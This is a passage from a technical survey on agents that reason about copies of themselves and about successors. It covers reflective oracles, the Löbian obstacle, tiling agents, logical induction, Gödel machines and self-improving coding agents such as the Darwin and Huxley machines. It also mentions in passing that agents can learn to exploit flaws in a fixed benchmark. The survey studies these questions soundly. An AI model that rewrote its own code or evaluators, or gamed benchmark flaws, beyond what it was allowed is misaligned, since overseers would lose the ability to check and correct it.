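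An opponent gives copies another reason to randomise, and whether they can coordinate their random choices can determine whether an equilibrium exists. In a penalty shoot-out from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, the shooter chooses left or right twice, forgets the first choice, and can score only if the two choices match. If the shooter favours one side, the goalkeeper dives that way. If the shooter chooses evenly and independently each time, the choices often fail to match, and the shooter would do better by always choosing one side. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Basing both choices on the same coin toss would restore one, but *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) points out that this kind of coordination assumes memory. Separate copies could instead receive the same random bits in advance.

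Without shared random bits, deciding whether such a game has even an approximate equilibrium is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Such problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step. A policy that passes the CDT test always exists, and finding one is PPAD-complete.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for two opposing teams whose members can coordinate their random choices before play. The method replaces each team with a single player who has perfect recall. This player tracks what the members know in common and chooses an instruction for each private observation a member might have made. If there are three such observations and two possible actions for each, the player chooses among 2³ = 8 sets of instructions.

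The resulting game can be exponentially larger than the original. Carminati and colleagues reduce its size by merging branches that lead to the same situation, much as memoisation avoids repeated simulations. Their representation has at most about H(b + 1)^(k + 1) entries, where H is the number of positions in the original game, b is the largest number of actions at any decision, and k measures how much the members' information differs. With 10,000 positions and at most two actions per decision, the bound is about 810,000 entries if k is 3 and about 10^14 if k is 20.

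A much better bound is unlikely. If 3SAT takes exponential time, as many computer scientists assume, then for any algorithm the exponential growth must depend on b as well as k. The method also requires every player to know how many moves have been made, so it can't handle absentmindedness, which includes the case of the driver and that of copies that can't tell which of them acts first.

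## Agents whose beliefs include agents like themselves

Copies can share one policy if they know they are copies. An agent that can't see another agent's code has only beliefs about what the other might be. If the other agent is in the same position, those beliefs have to cover what it believes about the first agent, what it thinks the first agent believes about it, and so on. This is a regress of beliefs, similar to the regress of simulations that occurs when two programs run each other.

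### Beliefs nested to a fixed depth

The simplest remedy is to stop at a fixed depth. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) does this with interactive POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of an agent that can't observe the state of its environment directly. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to plan. In an interactive POMDP, it also assigns probabilities to possible models of the other agent, each of which specifies what that agent believes, can observe and is trying to achieve.

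*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the finite version level by level. Let S be the set of physical states, and let M_l be the set of level-l models of the other agent. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about S. An agent at level l has beliefs about S × M_(l−1), the pairs of a physical state and a model one level down. In the tiger game, a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors, so an agent that considers three models of the other player tracks 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.

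The number of models grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Suppose an agent faces two others and considers three candidate models of each. It then has six models, and each of those contains six more. At depth four there are 6^4 = 1,296 models, and at depth ten about 60 million. The agent also has to solve a planning problem for each model before it can predict what that model would do.

Many of these models may be duplicates. If all agents consider the same three candidate models of a given agent at a given level, each level has at most nine different models, three for each of the three agents. The top level has only six, because the agent there models only the two others, so depth four needs 33 models and depth ten needs 87. Memoisation therefore reduces the growth with depth from exponential to linear, as it does for nested simulations.

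*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) finds a level-k policy in time that grows linearly with k when every agent can see the full state. The time is proportional to k × h × |S|², where h is the number of steps to plan and |S| is the number of states. With 1,000 states and 50 steps, this is about 200 million operations at level 4 and 400 million at level 8, times a constant.

Private observations make sharing much less effective. If an agent privately observes one of two things at each step, a single candidate model can produce up to 2^10 = 1,024 different beliefs after ten steps, and each may lead to a different action. Planning with private information is hard even without nesting. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps ahead in an ordinary POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory,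 a class that includes all of NP. A level-0 interactive POMDP is an ordinary POMDP, so the interactive version is at least as hard.

A fixed depth also guarantees a mistake when the agents are copies. A level-4 agent models other agents as level 3, so two level-4 copies each underestimate the other's level. Raising the level doesn't help, because it rises for both copies.

### The grain of truth

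To avoid this mistake, an agent has to include agents like itself among the possibilities it considers. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the other might use, and updates it after each move. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games between Bayesian players who know their own payoffs, see every move and choose best replies to their beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

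*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that meets the grain of truth condition. The set consists of grim trigger and versions of it that start defecting at a particular round even if the opponent hasn't defected. Whatever the prior over these strategies, the best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect, and this strategy is also in the set. If tit for tat is added, the best reply may no longer be in the set.

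Adding the missing strategy can start another regress, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If agent 2 adds agent 1's best reply to the strategies it considers, its own best reply may change. Agent 1 then has to add that new strategy, which may change agent 1's best reply, and so on.

A more ambitious option is to consider every computable environment, including any computable opponents in it. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does this with a prior that gives a probability of about 2^−K to an environment whose shortest description has K bits. But no program can learn to predict every computable opponent, by the diagonal argument. AIXI is therefore not computable, so its prior leaves out environments that contain another AIXI. If two AIXI agents meet, neither has a grain of truth, and they may never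 learn to predict each other.

Including every possible strategy, computable or not, doesn't work either. There are uncountably many, so no prior can give each of them a positive probability.

### Reflective oracles

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Leike and colleagues solved it with reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

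Each question has the form (T, x, p): does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p? Both the programs and the oracle can use random numbers. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every question, where the probabilities are those that T has when it uses this oracle:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers no.

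In all other cases, the oracle can give either answer or choose at random. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.5, and can answer either way in between. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the answer changes from yes to no at a single threshold and can be random only there. If the threshold is 0.4, the oracle in effect treats T as a program that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so programs that never halt can't block a prediction.

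The game of matching pennies shows why the oracle needs random answers. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose they submit these programs:

- Player 1's program asks whether player 2's program plays heads with probability greater than 1/2. It plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no.
- Player 2's program asks the same question about player 1's program. It plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no.

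If the oracle always answered yes to player 1's program, player 1 would always play heads. Player 2's program would then get a yes and always play tails, so the oracle's answer to player 1 would be false. If the oracle always answered no, player 1 would play tails and player 2 would play heads, so the answer would again be false.

The oracle must therefore answer player 1's program at random, which it can do only if player 2's program plays heads with probability exactly 1/2. That requires the oracle to answer yes to player 2's program half the time. Because this answer is also random, player 1's program must play heads exactly half the time too. Both programs thus play heads and tails with equal probability, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although neither contains an instruction to randomise.

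A similar exchange would let A and B, the agents from the start of the report, finish their computations. Suppose each asks the oracle whether the other is more likely than not to cooperate, and cooperates if the answer is yes. The oracle can consistently answer yes to both, no to both, or yes to each with probability 1/2. Different reflective oracles may have different fixed points, so agents that consult different oracles can predict each other wrongly.

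### Why reflective oracles exist but no program can compute one

A table can list the probability of answering yes to every possible question. Running all programs with these answers gives their output probabilities, and the two conditions then require each entry to be 1, require it to be 0, or allow it to be anything from 0 to 1. The permitted values always form an unbroken range, which makes it possible to apply a fixed-point theorem of the kind John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. The theorem guarantees that there is at least one table whose entries are all permitted when the programs run with its answers.

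This proof gives no way to find the table, but Leike and colleagues describe a search that approaches one:

1. Put all possible questions in a numbered list.
2. At stage k, give each of the first k questions a probability that is a multiple of 2^−k.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, and check whether their outputs so far violate either condition.
4. If the table passes, add the next question and refine the earlier probabilities slightly. If no such extension passes, go back a stage and try a different table.

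Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can return to a stage only finitely many times, and every probability converges to a final value. A function that a program can approach in this way is called limit-computable. Someone who stops the search gets an answer to each question reached so far, but has no general way to tell how close that answer is to the final one. Stage 10 alone has about 10^30 possible tables, because each of its ten probabilities can take 1,025 values, although the search has to check only some of them.

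A reflective oracle cannot be replaced by a program, unlike logical induction, which is a computable method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. If a program could calculate the probability of each of the oracle's answers to within 1/3, a second program could use it to calculate the oracle's answer about the second program's own output, and then output the opposite. The second program wouldn't consult the oracle or use random numbers, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, and that answer would be wrong.

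### What Bayesian agents learn with a shared oracle

The strategies that programs can follow with access to one particular reflective oracle include every computable strategy. They also include best replies to beliefs about the whole set of these strategies, as the grain of truth requires.

Ties are the main obstacle to calculating a best reply. A program can estimate the values of two moves more and more precisely, but if the values are equal, it can never determine whether one is higher. With a reflective oracle, the program can query which move is better, and the oracle must identify the better move if there is one. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either move is optimal.

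Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with suitable priors over this set approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game with known payoffs. The 2016 paper had claimed this without a full proof. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a result that seemed to rule this out. They considered games in which a small random amount changes each payoff. Two moves then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players don't randomise. But if a player of matching pennies doesn't randomise, an opponent who learns to predict that player will win every time. Foster and Young concluded that such players almost never learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the argument only works if payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers,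 which their setting excludes. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs through the probabilities it assigns to programs that don't halt, which can make two moves exactly equal in value.

Players who don't know the game may never reach an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, neither player knows that the game is matching pennies. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads and wins a third of the time. Player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But if its prior makes it almost certain that any change would mean zero reward forever, it never tries one, so it never discovers the mistake.

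Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If every agent does this, the probability that each is within any given small margin of a best reply approaches 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the agents initially don't know that other agents exist. The strategies are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them, but the result gives no bound on how long this takes.

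Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption that all players use the same oracle hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It also seems natural for copies, whose shared program could include the search for the oracle. The copies would still have to stop searching for the oracle at the same stage, since its answers can change from one stage to the next.

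### Predicting one's own actions

An agent has to work out what it will do later even if it knows its environment perfectly. AIXI does this by planning over all future sequences of actions and observations. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, planning ten steps ahead means considering 4^10 sequences, or about a million.

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as a way to approximate AIXI through learning, without an exhaustive search. Self-AIXI has beliefs about which policy it is following as well as about its environment. For each possible action, it estimates the total reward it would get if it then behaved as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

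Such an estimate can take much less computation with sampling than with a full search. If the agent had a usable predictive model, drawing 1,000 ten-step futures for each of two actions would take 20,000 predicted steps. But exact beliefs about all computable environments would still be uncomputable.

Self-AIXI optimises only its next action, but the improvements can build on each other. Once it has seen itself choose better actions, it predicts that it will continue to do so. Optimising the next action given that prediction is like planning two steps ahead. Once it predicts this behaviour too, its effective planning depth increases again.

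Catt et al. argued that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, but their proof assumes that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers, which is another grain-of-truth condition. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. both show how to satisfy this condition with reflective oracles.

The proof also assumes that the agent's predicted behaviour isn't much further from optimal after an unusual action than after one it would normally take. Nobody has proved that this holds for any particular set of hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for a prior like AIXI's. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has Self-AIXI keep exploring by choosing a random action with a small fixed probability. It proves, without such special assumptions, that the agent's performance eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible.

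### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, whereas the agent described by Meulemans and colleagues combines them. Each of this agent's hypotheses describes a complete universe, including the agent's own behaviour. The agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as after its observations, so its own cooperation can be evidence that a similar agent will cooperate too. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, which the previous section applied to policies, but here the agent has to learn how similar the other agent is.

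Their main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs, in which two identical agents care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from a large set. Cooperating gains a point if the other agent is a copy and loses one if it isn't, so an agent cooperates when it assigns a probability above one half to facing a copy.

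Suppose α is 10%, so both agents begin by defecting. Let m be the fraction of policies, weighted by the prior, that would have defected in every round so far. A copy was certain to match the agent's moves, while an independently drawn policy had only probability m of doing so. The probability that the other agent is a copy is therefore

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

If 5% of policies always defect and half of the remaining ones drop out after each round, the agents' beliefs change as follows:

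| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 28.8% | 28% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 40% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 50.4% |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. They never see each other's code or run a simulation, but they lose four rounds of cooperation while they gather evidence. If 20% of policies always defected instead, the probability that the other agent is a copy would never rise above 36%, and the agents would defect forever.

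Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a large α. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing both agents in a two-agent universe takes roughly 1,000 bits if they are copies and 2,000 if they are unrelated programs of the same length. They prove that a prior based on description length always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the rest of the universe. But pairs of unrelated programs vastly outnumber pairs of copies, so the shorter description doesn't by itself determine α.

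A shorter description can also speed up learning. By a standard result about Bayesian prediction, an agent's total expected prediction error, in bits, is at most the negative base-2 logarithm of the prior probability it gave to the truth. For the two copies, this limit is about 1,000 bits if the agent considers them together and 2,000 if it considers them separately. These are upper limits, so the actual reduction in error could be smaller than 1,000 bits.

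To apply this to all computable universes, the researchers again have to ensure that the agent's hypotheses include agents like itself. Predicting actions and observations together isn't enough. Meulemans and colleagues report that Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, an agent that makes such predictions with an ordinary universal prior, and found that its own behaviour falls outside its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with either a reflective oracle or what they call a Reflective Universal Inductor. They prove the existence of this inductor, a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose agents use the same predictor.

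Meulemans and colleagues show that an ordinary Bayesian agent can cooperate without beliefs about copies of itself if it gives enough probability to an environment that copies its moves. This belief is false, because the other agent makes its own choices, but the agent sees nothing in the game that contradicts it.

In general environments, agents may not know how rewards work or see everything that happens. For every combination of deterministic policies in these environments, there are beliefs under which each agent considers its own policy optimal and never observes anything to the contrary. Accurate predictions of what actually happens therefore don't guarantee good results unless the agents also explore.

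Meulemans and colleagues propose that agents that can't plan indefinitely far ahead plan k steps and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. With a fixed k, the proof that these agents approach optimal replies to their beliefs needs the same unproven assumption as Self-AIXI. The proof doesn't need that assumption if k keeps growing and the calculations become more accurate. But with two actions and two observations per step, an exhaustive search over 20 steps covers about a million times as many sequences as one over 10.

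## Trusting a successor that cannot be simulated

An agent that relies on predictions of its own behaviour expects to remain much the same. A parent agent that builds a more capable successor can't expect the successor to be much the same as itself, and it usually can't simulate the successor in advance either. The forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* notes that a parent that simply models its successor's decisions can't rule out a bad decision, unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the parent.

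The parent can still reason about the standards the successor will apply. Someone who can't predict a chess program's moves can read its code and confirm that it makes only legal ones. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict in detail what a more intelligent agent would do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced their work, presents this reasoning as part of keeping AI aligned with human interests once the AI can improve itself.

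Standard Bayesian decision theory is poorly suited to this problem because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, it assumes agents that already know every logical consequence of what they know. A parent agent of this kind could read its successor's code and know at once everything the successor would do.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a parent runs a power plant and takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system S that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Here safe(a) means "action a is safe" and, as before, □p means "p has a proof in S".

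1. The successor takes an action a only after it finds a proof of safe(a). The parent can establish this from the successor's code, so it knows that □safe(a) holds for whatever the successor does.
2. The parent can't predict which action that will be. To approve the successor, it therefore needs □safe(a) → safe(a) for every action a.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □safe(a) → safe(a) also proves safe(a). If S proved the implication for every action, it would prove every action safe, including opening all the valves at once.
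4. S proves only true statements, so it can't prove the implication for every action. The parent has to reject a successor whose standards are the same as its own.

This is the Löbian obstacle, and a longer proof search doesn't remove it. If the parent could predict the successor's action, it could try to prove that this one action is safe, but then it would be doing the successor's computation itself.

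The simplest remedy is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. Let S₀ be the original system, and let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom that whatever S₀ proves safe is safe. A parent that uses S₁ can approve a successor that uses S₀. S₂ adds the same axiom about S₁, and so on.

A parent that uses S₁₀ can have ten generations of successors, which use S₉ down to S₀, and the last of them can't approve a successor. If the agent rewrites its code once a day, it has to stop after ten days. Even a parent whose system includes all the numbered levels has to give its successor a particular level, such as the millionth, and each later generation has to use a lower one. Each generation can also prove less than its parent could, although it was meant to be more capable.

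The same problem affects many standard models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists three common assumptions: an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, these assumptions yield Löb's theorem. Logics of knowledge usually add that whatever an agent knows is true (□p → p for every p), which lets them prove every statement. Logics of belief also prove every statement if they add only that the agent never believes a contradiction. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this while keeping a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief.

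### Tiling agents and their limits

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors like themselves indefinitely. They called this tiling, because the same design repeats from one generation to the next. One of their constructions, Marcello's waterfall, uses an endless descending series of systems, each of which trusts the next.

Endless trust leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button. If it trusts its successor to ensure this, it has no need to press the button today. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and so does every later generation. Each agent has a proof that the button will be pressed, but nobody ever presses it. *Embedded Agency* describes such agents as usually consistent but unsound, meaning that they never contradict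 themselves but believe some false statements.

The forum post *Vingean Reflection*, which records discussions at a MIRI workshop, reports that two constructions, a modified waterfall and model polymorphism, avoid both problems. Model polymorphism defines goals in terms of an unspecified number of remaining steps, which falls by one with each generation. Because the axioms don't fix the number, every generation can use the same system.

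Neither construction gives an agent full trust in agents like itself. The post describes three cases that show what is missing:

- An agent proves a difficult statement and writes the statement in a notebook. A week later it can conclude from the entry that it once had a proof, but by Löb's theorem it can't generally conclude that the statement is true. It has to prove the statement again, unless it also wrote down the proof and can check it. Memoisation, which made nested simulations tractable, therefore fails for an agent that can't trust its own notes.
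- An agent facing a hard decision sees that a copy in the same situation has worked the problem out and chosen action a. It could save time by doing the same. But a waterfall agent trusts only its successors, and model polymorphism lets an agent trust a copy's future decisions but not the decision it faces now.
- An agent with a strict safety rule can't prove that it will itself be safe tomorrow, so the rule tells it to shut down. Waterfall agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves whenever they examine their own code. Model polymorphism avoids it without a rewrite.

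Nik Weaver proposed that an agent should act on a statement if it has a proof of the statement, a proof that such a proof exists, or any longer chain of this kind. This makes the notebook usable, but it doesn't allow the agent to imitate a copy, because the agent can't tell how long the chain behind the copy's action is.

A commenter on the post argued that agents shouldn't be able to imitate copies so easily. If a trustworthy predictor announced that the agent was about to take action a, the agent could conclude that a was safe, and then take it. The prediction would be correct for any action, including a disastrous one. Some agent must have checked that the action is safe, so the post now specifies that the copy made its decision without imitating anyone else.

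Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented model polymorphism in HOL4, a proof assistant, in 2015. Their method lets the user infer p from "p has a proof", but it needs an extra axiom that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Model polymorphism requires an infinite hierarchy of such sets. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted that they had apparently not built a proof checker that could run inside HOL, and found it hard to predict how useful the methods would be in practice. A reply to the review expressed agreement and said that follow-up work was slow because parts of HOL were unpolished.

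### Trust in proofs of limited length

A parent can also limit its trust to short proofs. For any particular n, Peano Arithmetic can prove that if safe(a) has a proof of at most n symbols, then a is safe. A single short proof can't cover every n, because Critch's version of Löb's theorem would then apply. The parent needs a separate proof for each n, and these proofs have to get longer as n grows, as proofs of consistency do.

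The successor's budget may therefore have to be smaller than the parent's. Suppose the parent needs 2n symbols to establish trust in proofs of n symbols. A parent with a budget of a billion symbols could then approve a successor with a budget of 500 million, and after 20 generations the budget would be below 1,000. If the parent needed n² symbols, the budget would fall to about 31,600 in the first generation, 178 in the second and 13 in the third. If fewer than n symbols were enough, the budget wouldn't have to shrink at all. Which of these is possible depends on the constant factors in the length of consistency proofs, which are unsettled and also decide some of bounded FairBot's matches.

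For this reason, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

### Logical induction

Proof gives a parent either certainty about its successor or no information at all. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. The traders are all the programs that run in polynomial time. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and it uses these prices as its probabilities.

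The prices have a self-trust property. In the limit, the market's probability for a statement, conditional on its price being above 0.9 on some later day, is at least 0.9. If this probability stayed noticeably lower, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying shares on that condition and selling them later for more than 0.9. The algorithm therefore trusts its later probabilities without knowing what they will be, as Vingean reflection requires. The formal version of the property blurs the 0.9 threshold slightly, so that a sentence such as "my later price will be below 0.9" can't create a contradiction.

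The published algorithm finds each day's prices by brute-force search. If n statements are for sale on day n and each price is a multiple of 2^−n, it has about 2^(n²) combinations of prices to search. On day 20 that is 2^400, or about 10^120. The guarantee also applies only in the limit, so it doesn't establish that the prices on any particular day are trustworthy.

A parent needs to trust its successor's actions as well as its beliefs. *Embedded Agency* observes that results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of decision-makers, such as agents that accept any outcome above a fixed threshold. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends these results to agents that maximise expected utility. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoners. A parent that reasons probabilistically needs only to expect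 its successor's choices to be at least as good on average as its own, rather than prove that each one is safe. The paper also sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that its original beliefs recommend, like the absent-minded driver who keeps to the plan he made in the bar.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. While the program does its ordinary work, a second part of it searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the program's code, hardware and environment, and the utility it is meant to maximise. The program switches to new code when the search finds a proof that switching now gives a higher expected utility than continuing the search.

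Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that continuing to search for a better one isn't worthwhile. Any rewrite it makes is therefore optimal as far as its axioms can establish. The time spent on proofs also counts, because the machine could have used it to earn reward.

The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search. To replace the proof search, however, it has to prove that the new version's later rewrites will also be beneficial, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that proving a rewrite increases utility doesn't show that the new program can solve problems that were in principle beyond the old one's resources.

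Finding such proofs for real software may be hopeless. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and changing software. Adding a testing tool that seems sure to help may worsen the performance of a model trained to use different tools. A proof that the tool helps would have to account for the model's response to it, which depends on billions of weights.

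### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats five steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate language model read the record of a task that the parent failed and suggest one general improvement.
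3. Have the parent write this improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get another 140.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The language model's weights never change, so parents and children differ only in the software around the model.

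Step 1 favours agents with high scores and few working children. To get an agent's weight, the system takes a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the agent's score and divides it by one more than the agent's number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1. An agent that solves 30% and has none has a weight of 0.12/1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

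After 80 children, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have confirmed are solvable. The starting agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included editing part of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

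The researchers also tested simpler versions of the system. These scores are for subsets of each benchmark:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Keeping the archive made the largest difference. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

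One run on SWE-bench took two weeks and cost about $22,000, most of which went on testing successors. About 41 of the 80 successors could still edit code. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing those 41 would account for roughly $14,000. With a cheaper model, 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best agent scored 59.5%. The best agent from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini, scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely more than the starting agent's 35.6%. Most of the gain on Polyglot therefore seems to depend on the model used during the run, although Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements are general.

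### How well a score predicts later descendants

The Darwin machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested this assumption and found it weak. The quantities that earlier systems used to choose parents had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with the success of an agent's later descendants. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 19% of the variation in descendants' success (0.44²).

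The Huxley machine judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. It pools the tests taken by all members of the clade and calculates the fraction passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 18 of 30. A scores higher on its own, but its clade has passed 35% of its tests and B's has passed 55%, so the machine is more likely to modify B again.

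The estimate correlated with later success on the two benchmarks at 0.78 and 0.63. But it can't help with a newly built successor, which has no descendants and therefore only its own score. To learn much about the successor's lineage, the parent has to let it build successors of its own.

The Huxley machine also allocates tests based on results, whereas the Darwin machine gives every working child a fixed set of tests, even if the child fails the first nine in a row. After each test, the Huxley machine either runs another or creates a new agent, and it allows more agents as the number of tests grows. For each agent, it draws a random success rate that fits the results so far, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few tests therefore still has a chance, while one that keeps failing soon stops being picked.

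On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the best agent the Huxley machine found solved 34 (56.7%), compared with 30 (50%) and 32 (53.3%) for two earlier systems. That difference could easily be chance. The saving in computation is clearer, since the Huxley machine used roughly 500 CPU-hours and the Darwin machine used 2.38 times as many, roughly 1,200.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew the true value of each clade. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that finding proofs takes no time. In practice, the time needed to search for proofs is the main reason nobody can run a Gödel machine.

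### Results from 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing agents but changes how an agent decides what to rewrite. In the earlier systems, each rewrite responds to one failed task. The Mendel machine can also compare one agent's results on two tasks, or the results of two agents from different lines on the same task. It makes these comparisons using tests it has already run.

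Comparing failed tasks helps locate a defect in an agent's code. Suppose success on a task depends on five parts of the code, and one of them is defective. After a single failure, a rewrite that targets one of the five at random has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the right one. If a second task fails from the same cause and depends on only two of those parts, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the comparison does point to a shared defect.

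The Mendel machine raised its score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. The resulting software scored 96.9% when the researchers moved it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system also scored 78.3% on the same kind of 60-task test where the Huxley machine scored 56.7%. The two systems used different models, so the difference doesn't reflect the method alone.

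The Darwin machine's agents can't alter some parts of it, including the procedure for proposing improvements, which people wrote. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit this procedure too, so that they can get better at tasks other than coding without relying on coding skill to improve themselves.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the tests evolve along with the agents. A fixed benchmark stops being informative once agents solve nearly all of it, and agents can learn to exploit its flaws. But when both agents and tests change, they can drift from the original goal. The system therefore adopts a new evaluator only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator.

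### What a proof and a test guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study the gate, the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed successor. An ideal gate would always finish, never accept a successor that isn't an improvement, and never reject one that is. No such gate exists for arbitrary programs. Suppose the parent fails at some task, and consider this successor:

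```
run the gate on the parent and on my own source code
if the gate accepts me: fail at the task
otherwise: succeed at the task
```

The gate is wrong either way, because the successor is no better than its parent if the gate accepts it and is an improvement if the gate rejects it. This is the same construction as the program that defeats its own predictor.

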